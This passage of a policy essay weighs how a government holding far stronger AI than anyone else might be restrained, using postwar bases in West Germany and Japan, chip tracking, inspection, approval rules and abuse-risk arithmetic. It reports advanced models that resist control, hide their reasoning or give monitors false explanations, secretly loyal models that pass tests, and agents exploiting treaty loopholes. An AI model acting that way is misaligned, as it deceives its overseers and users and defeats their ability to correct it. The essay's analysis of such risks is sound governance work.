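No government was in that position in late 2026, but a gap had already opened between the strongest AI and the AI that outsiders could see. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they have released (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 24 November 2026). People inside and outside the companies were debating whether future frontier models should stay in-house. If they did, outsiders would have to judge the companies' lead from occasional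 results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude.

Forethought thinks a company is the least likely kind of AI project to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force, can watch what the company does and can take it over. The holder in this example is therefore a government, though it may have got its AI by taking over a company.

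Following the example also requires the AI to do what the holder wants. Mills's sources said the strongest internal models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. An occupier could order a regiment home and expect it to go, but a holder that cannot control its AI cannot promise other countries anything about what the AI will do.

### Which capabilities to keep

The West German list worked best where it named a field and an event that would end Allied control of it. The holder could follow that model and keep two powers. It would stop an armed attack by one state on another if the victim asked for help. It would also stop other countries from building an equally strong AI until they passed an agreed safety inspection. The Allies similarly controlled parts of West German trade policy only until the country joined the relevant organisations. The holder's list would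 leave out trade, policing, elections and the choice of allies.

Such a list would restrict an AI holder much less than it restricted the Allies. An air base cannot draft a tax law or run an election campaign, but a general AI that can plan a missile defence can probably do both. The list would limit what the holder may use its AI for without reducing what the AI can do. Eisenhower's published order for Okinawa had the same weakness.

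Limits on ability would be better than limits on purpose. Patell and Guest consider leaving the dangerous abilities out of the AI, but these may appear on their own as systems become more capable in general, so developers would have to keep finding and removing them. Limits on weapons look more practical. In 1987 Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, used the term "active shields" for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and Patell and Guest revive the idea. Other countries would have to confirm that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them and that the holder had few ordinary weapons.

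Both sides would also try to fool the sensors. The holder might want a shield to detect a false attack, and an enemy might want it to miss a real one. A geographical limit is easier to build because the weapon only has to determine its own location. Nuclear weapons already carry locks against unauthorised launch, which shows that a military will accept some built-in restraint. But those locks restrain individual officers, not the state, which keeps the codes.

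A holder that had only shields could still ask its AI to design ordinary weapons the next year, so the list would have to cover what the AI may design as well as what the holder may deploy.

### Where the AI runs and who inspects it

The postwar bases stood on the host's land, where residents could see them and officials could count them. Spain could keep American bombers out of the base at Morón in 2026 because the base is on Spanish territory. An AI holder can run everything at home, without relying on other countries for anything they could later refuse. It can also copy its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Unlike a bomber, the weights can be in several places at once, so an inspector who finds one copy can't tell from it how many others exist.

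Chips are easier to count than copies of an AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its search for large sites identified the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

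Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. This works well for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One automated classifier recognised every site above that size in its test and missed every site below it. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks like ordinary commercial equipment. If a state is actively hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous ability, so a site too small to matter when inspections begin may matter a few years later.

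New chips are much easier to track than old ones because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and another, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors who start early would therefore have fewer chips unaccounted for. Even then, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips cannot rule out researchers finding better algorithms in a small secret data centre.

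Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

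The three that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical ones until researchers have made much more progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

The holder in this example should therefore accept resident inspectors from several other countries, let them talk to staff in private and allow them to publish what they find. Japan had no such check on American warships. The holder would also be inspecting everyone else's AI under its second power, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification can itself centralise information and power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

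Most of this research is about rivals who inspect each other. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain that an agreement that only verifies compliance might hold because each state knows the others will retaliate if it cheats, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. A sole holder would have much less to fear from this, since nobody else has a comparable AI to release from the agreement's limits. Inspectors could prove that the holder had broken the agreement and publish the proof, but still have no way to stop it.

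This is the best argument for putting some of the holder's chips under the physical control of other countries, which could then seize or destroy them. That would give those countries something like the power a host has over a base. Patell and Guest warn that a stake that looks enormous today could be trivial to a holder that AI has made much richer, so they suggest increasing it as the holder's economy grows. Davidson's article for Forethought mentions a cruder version, in which the holder puts its data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

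### What triggers the use of its powers

Prior consultation in Japan shows what to avoid. The Americans decided when they had to ask, Japan could not check, and secret exceptions covered the most sensitive cases. The holder should have to publish every exception, and the country it proposes to help or act in should have to agree first. West Germany got a rule like that for Allied troop security in 1954.

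Requiring agreement is harder when there is little time. A few hours might have mattered in Korea, and an attack carried out by AI might leave only minutes. The holder could ask in advance for consent that covers one kind of attack for a set period. An exception for emergencies would be less safe, because the holder would decide what counted as an emergency.

Governments have so far concentrated on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions by AI, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The rule would help against accidents, but it would do little for a country worried about the holder's intentions, because the human would be one of the holder's own officers.

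The holder's parliament could be a better check, but existing American law was written for armies. Presidents have started limited military operations without asking Congress, reporting to it within 48 hours and stopping within 60 days. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that would have required more consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI might disarm a country in an afternoon without involving any soldiers, which would fall outside that definition. The law also leaves a gap for secret operations, because a president can limit notice of them to eight members of Congress.

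The holder's law should therefore base its approval rules on what happens to the other country. The rules should apply whenever the AI disables a foreign state's weapons, communications or government, however short the operation is and whether people or machines carry it out.

Voters and soldiers also restrained the occupiers in ways no treaty mentioned. The United States needed thousands of people to run its bases, and some of them told others what they knew. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators today depend on others to keep power, and that an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders could remove this dependence. The holder could keep some of the old restraint by requiring several named people, in different institutions, to approve each use. This is a weaker safeguard than an army that might refuse an order, but several people would know about each use.

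### Elections, policing and hidden loyalties

The occupiers interfered in politics most easily when somebody in the host country wanted them to. Japanese conservatives took the CIA's money without knowing its source, and West German officials used Allied wiretaps to get around their own constitution. So the holder should refuse to use its retained AI for another country's campaigns or police work even if that country's government asks. A rule requiring only the government's consent would have allowed most of what went wrong in West Germany.

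AI would also reach much further into daily life than the bases did. If the holder sells its AI abroad, foreign officials, judges and journalists may use it for much of their work, and its advice could favour the holder's interests without anyone paying politicians or intercepting mail.

Research on secret loyalties deals with this possibility, and the closest postwar counterpart is the secret agreement. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal AI as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. They report that people can already train simple secretly loyal models that pass tests of their outputs. They also describe a publicly deployed model that looked up one individual's views before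 answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior may have been unintended, but users who did not know about it could not allow for it.

A hidden loyalty in an AI model is in some ways worse than a secret treaty. Anyone who found the 1960 record on nuclear ships in either government's files could read it, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. Ministers and diplomats also have to know about a secret treaty, while a hidden loyalty might need only the few people who trained the model.

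An inspector can question an AI in ways that no one could question a foreign minister. The inspector can test the same model on thousands of invented elections, changing one detail each time, and a consistent tilt towards one side should show up, so the problem may be manageable. The tests work less well if the model recognises them, and Mills's sources said that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give monitors a false explanation.

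In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe four defences: securing the systems used to build the AI, checking its training data, testing the finished model and monitoring it in use. They consider all four seriously underdeveloped. They also thought that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for a hidden master across many situations, but that assessment is probably less reassuring since the reports of November 2026.

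The practical equivalent of a ban on secret agreements is for the holder to let other countries' experts examine the training records and test every model it exports. A host should also keep a second AI from another supplier for its elections office, courts and police. The second AI might be weaker, but the host could use it to check the holder's model and could switch to it if necessary.

### What ends the arrangement

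West Germany could end the Allied emergency power by passing a law, and Japan gained the right to leave its security treaty with a year's notice. The holder could similarly let its powers expire after ten years unless most other countries voted to renew them, and let any country that passed the safety inspection build its own AI before then.

A holder's powers should end by default. Under the 1952 arrangements for bases in Japan, the Americans could stay on any site still in dispute, so they gained from delay. Patell and Guest mention a rule with the opposite default in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A holder's powers could lapse automatically too, with the chips in foreign custody as the penalty for ignoring the deadline.

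West Germany and Japan recovered economically over time, which made their cooperation more valuable and their governments harder to pressure. An AI holder's lead might instead widen over time, especially if its AI does its research. A country that accepts a weak clause in the hope of renegotiating it later, as Japan did in 1951, might then have nothing left to bargain with.

Other people would also find it much harder to see that the holder had left. The last Soviet-era troops left Germany in August 1994, and people could watch them go. A holder can delete its weights in front of inspectors but keep a copy, and its researchers will remember how they built the AI. Even if the holder kept no copy, deletion might only delay a new model by the time it takes to train one.

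To be credible to other countries, an exit would have to change who controls the machines. The holder could move enough of its chips into joint custody that it could no longer run its AI at full scale alone, or it could help others catch up. However, joint custody would not cover hidden chips, and sharing the AI could give it to a government with worse intentions than the holder's. A ten-year limit would end the holder's permission, but it would not reduce the holder's power without one of these steps.

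A sole holder may also face no outside pressure, since it would have no rival like the Soviet Union to publicise its failures. Its own voters might object, but American voters tolerated direct rule in Okinawa for twenty years after the occupation of mainland Japan ended.

### How the risk adds up

A holder that is unlikely to abuse its power in any given year can still be dangerous if it keeps that power for long enough. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of serious abuse, meaning that the holder uses its AI to overrule another country's government on something outside the list. Between West German sovereignty in 1955 and the settlement of 1990, 35 years passed. The chance of getting through 35 years without abuse is 0.99³⁵, or about 0.70, so the chance of at least one abuse is about 30 percent. For a yearly chance *p* and *n* years, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

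| Yearly chance of abuse | Over 10 years | Over 35 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.35% | 3% | 12% | 30% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 83% | 99% |

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the postwar record doesn't provide a better figure. The occupiers interfered in local politics within a few years, so the yearly chance of some abuse was much higher, but none of them used force to take back the government of West Germany or mainland Japan. The 0.35 percent row is there for comparison with a related danger, an AI-enabled coup. Davidson puts the chance of one at about 10 percent over the next 30 years, according to Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which works out to 0.35 percent a year if the risk is constant.

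The annual chance probably would not be constant. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years as institutions settle down, the cumulative chance is about 13 percent over 35 years and never exceeds 14 percent. If it starts at 1 percent and doubles every twenty years, perhaps because the lead is widening and later leaders feel less bound by the original promise, the cumulative chance is 49 percent over 35 years and over 99 percent in a century. Whether the risk rises or falls matters more than a modest error in the starting figure.

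The calculation also changes if nobody knows how risky the holder is. Suppose the yearly risk of abuse is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of abuse over a century falls from 63 to 47 percent, because the safer kind of holder would probably behave well throughout. A clean record is then only weak evidence that the holder is the safer kind. After 35 years without abuse, the probability has risen only from 50 to 65 percent. That also assumes people would notice an abuse, and the CIA's payments in Japan stayed officially unconfirmed for nearly half a century.

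At these rates, shortening the term reduces the risk more than finding a better holder does. An arrangement that carries a risk of 1 percent a year and ends after ten years has a total risk of about 10 percent. A holder half as dangerous, left in place for a century, has a total risk of 39 percent. But a short term helps only if the capability ends with it, and the holder could use a single abuse to make its position permanent. By contrast, the Okinawan administration had to face another election within two months of removing an elected mayor.

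### Whether AI could enforce the promise

The strongest reply is that AI itself might solve the problem of trust. The post *freeing thucydides*, which credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, starts with why states do not disarm. Each would save money if all of them did, but whoever disarms first must rely on the others' promise not to take advantage. The American states solved a similar problem by giving control of their forces to a federal government, but rival powers have never had a global institution they trusted with enough force to bind them. An AI in control of weapons might follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee.

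Such an AI could also be easier to check than a government. Rival powers could train it together, examine its weights and hold them in joint custody, so that neither could change it alone. They would need only enough evidence that it was trustworthy to prefer the deal to the war or defeat they would otherwise risk.

The postwar cases make an AI enforcer more attractive. Prime ministers changed, Sato took his copy of the nuclear minute home, and West Germany could not ask any court what "Germany as a whole" meant. An AI enforcer need not forget an agreement or lose the file. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes keeping copies of the original AI and reloading them to check whether later ones have drifted from their purpose. The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.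 In the calculation, an enforcer that worked could bring the yearly chance of abuse close to zero and keep it there.

The argument is persuasive for two powers of roughly equal strength but much weaker for a sole holder that has already won. Joint custody requires a second party strong enough to insist on it, and the holder itself would build, train and house the enforcer. The post accepts that a settlement would serve whoever had power when it was made, and that leaders whose AIs were loyal to them personally could shut everyone else out for good. One reader objected that as the stakes rise, fear of losing might lead to war before anyone reaches a deal.

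Even a reliable enforcer would need good rules. *Treaty-Following AI* lists some remaining difficulties, including how intrusive the monitoring would have to be and the risk that AI agents would exploit loopholes in the text. The 1960 arrangements with Japan had many loopholes, and an AI that followed them exactly would have let the nuclear-armed ships in because the secret record allowed it. An enforcer built to resist all changes would also prevent corrections to the rules, such as the Allies' removal of item after item from their list between 1949 and 1954.

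The enforcer is therefore most useful if governments agree on it before anyone has won. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that the United States and China should both prefer a promise to share power while neither knows which will come out ahead, and that the deal's benefit shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. It also warns that early deals could commit people to terms they do not yet understand. One reader doubted that the stronger side would keep its word, since powerful parties have often broken such deals. Joint custody of chips and weights would have to start when the deal is made, while both sides could still enforce it.

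In late 2026 the two governments were still at an early stage of this. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Such a channel would let them talk after an incident, but not inspect each other's strongest models.
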